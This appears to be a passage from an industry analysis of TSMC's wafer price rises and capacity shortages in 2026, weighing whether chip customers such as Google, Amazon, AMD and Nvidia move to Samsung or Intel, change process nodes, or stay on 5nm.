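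A customer that moves to Intel also faces uncertainty about what comes after 18A-P, because Intel could pause or abandon 14A if too few customers commit to it, according to The Next Web (2026). *Winning Tesla With 14A Is A Big Boost For Intel's Foundry Business* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that Intel has a partnership to use 14A at Elon Musk's Terafab. But TSMC was negotiating over the same project in October.

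Intel has made more visible progress in packaging. Its EMIB method places a small silicon bridge under neighbouring dies to connect them. In November, Microsoft became the first company to announce that it would use EMIB for its own Azure chips. 박 points out that this agreement is separate from the 18A-P contract.

A customer can use Intel's EMIB packaging and still buy its dies from TSMC, so packaging orders for Intel don't necessarily take wafer orders from TSMC. Wei has welcomed the extra capacity. TweakTown's *AMD, Google, Tesla, and Groq turn to Samsung Foundry* relayed a rumour that Google had ordered 3 million TPUs from Intel, but Google has been adopting EMIB, so Intel might only be packaging those chips.

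### Changing process within TSMC

Customers can also move a product to TSMC's 2nm process or keep it on 5nm for longer. Moving to 2nm requires a new layout and new circuit blocks, but the customer's designers already know TSMC's tools and engineers.

Rumoured prices for a 2nm wafer range from 10–20% to about 50% above the 3nm price. A chip moved to 2nm would have to shrink by 9–17% at the lower prices, or by a third at the highest, to keep its silicon cost the same. A 15% rise on 3nm alone would almost remove the smaller premium and encourage customers to move to 2nm, but later reports of increases on all advanced nodes make that less likely.

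Apple is moving its A20 Pro phone processor to 2nm. AMD has chosen 2nm for its Venice server CPU and for the compute dies of its MI400 accelerator. Chiam and colleagues said the shortage of 3nm wafers was speeding up phone makers' planned moves to 2nm.

Large AI chips are harder to move to a new node early in its life. If 65% of 100 mm² dies work and defects fall at random, only about 3% of 800 mm² dies would have no defects. TSMC's yields have probably improved since the 60–70% estimate, and designers can switch off faulty parts or divide a processor into smaller dies. Even so, an early 2nm process is a bigger risk for a company with very large dies than for a phone maker.

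2nm capacity is also short, which is why Amazon and Google were reportedly looking at Samsung. TSMC expects to more than double its yearly 2nm capacity in 2027, according to 张.

Customers who stay on 5nm avoid the cost of a new design. A 5nm wafer costs a rumoured $16,000, 20% less than a 3nm wafer, but the same chip needs about 30% more area on 5nm, so its silicon costs about 4% more. If 3nm prices rose by 15% and 5nm prices stayed the same, the chip's silicon would cost about 10% less on 5nm. If 5nm prices also rose, by 10%, almost none of that saving would remain.

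These differences are small compared with the electricity a newer chip saves, which matters a lot to a data centre with a fixed power supply.

Nvidia is the main AI company still using the 5nm family on a large scale, for its Blackwell GPUs. Chiam and colleagues attributed Blackwell's expected lead over Rubin in 2026 to a more mature product and supply chain, not to wafer prices. Smaller customers that can't get enough 3nm wafers may sell their existing products for longer. But TSMC is converting 5nm machines to 3nm, so this could become harder too.

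### Do TSMC's price rises help its rivals?

The shortage is bringing Samsung and Intel more enquiries. In March, Chiam and colleagues predicted that it might push customers towards them, and the list of companies in talks with them has grown since. According to TrendForce's summary of Nikkei, Samsung attracts customers because it has capacity available, even though its yields are worse.

There is much less evidence that customers are leaving because of price. Tesla uses both TSMC and Samsung, and Apple reportedly had political reasons to choose Intel. In the reports about Amazon, Google and AMD, the reason given is TSMC's limited supply. A company that can't get wafers from TSMC might go to Samsung even if Samsung charged more for each working chip.

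Rivals could also respond to TSMC's increases by raising their own prices. If TSMC charges 10% more, Samsung or Intel can do the same and remain as competitive as before. In *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*, Li (July 2026) described a debate over whether Intel and others would now have more freedom to do this.

Samsung seems to have raised its prices before TSMC, by the end of August, judging by the Wallstreetcn headline about TSMC following it with rises of 10–15%. Nikkei had reported TSMC's plans for 2027 a month earlier, which may have made Samsung's decision easier. High demand could also explain it. Price was still an obstacle in the Qualcomm talks in September, which suggests Samsung would not accept just any price to win the order.

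J.P. Morgan expected Intel to gain little from TSMC's higher prices, according to TrendForce, because TSMC would keep its technical lead with its next processes, A16 and A14. TSMC's results in 2026 support this view, since its revenue and market share grew while its customers were talking to rivals. Samsung can also win orders without reducing TSMC's sales when TSMC's factories are already full.

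Wei nevertheless told analysts in July that TSMC considers the competition in every business decision, and in October that the company did not intend to leave business to others. Each order that Samsung or Intel wins gives it more experience with outside designs and more chances to improve its yield. The customer also gets a tested design at a second foundry, which makes its next move cheaper and strengthens its position in price talks with TSMC.

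It will probably become clear whether customers can leave TSMC in 2028 and 2029, when several of these chips are due and TSMC's new 3nm factories should have eased the shortage. If rivals' yields are still much lower than TSMC's, customers may return to TSMC, as Google did with Tensor.
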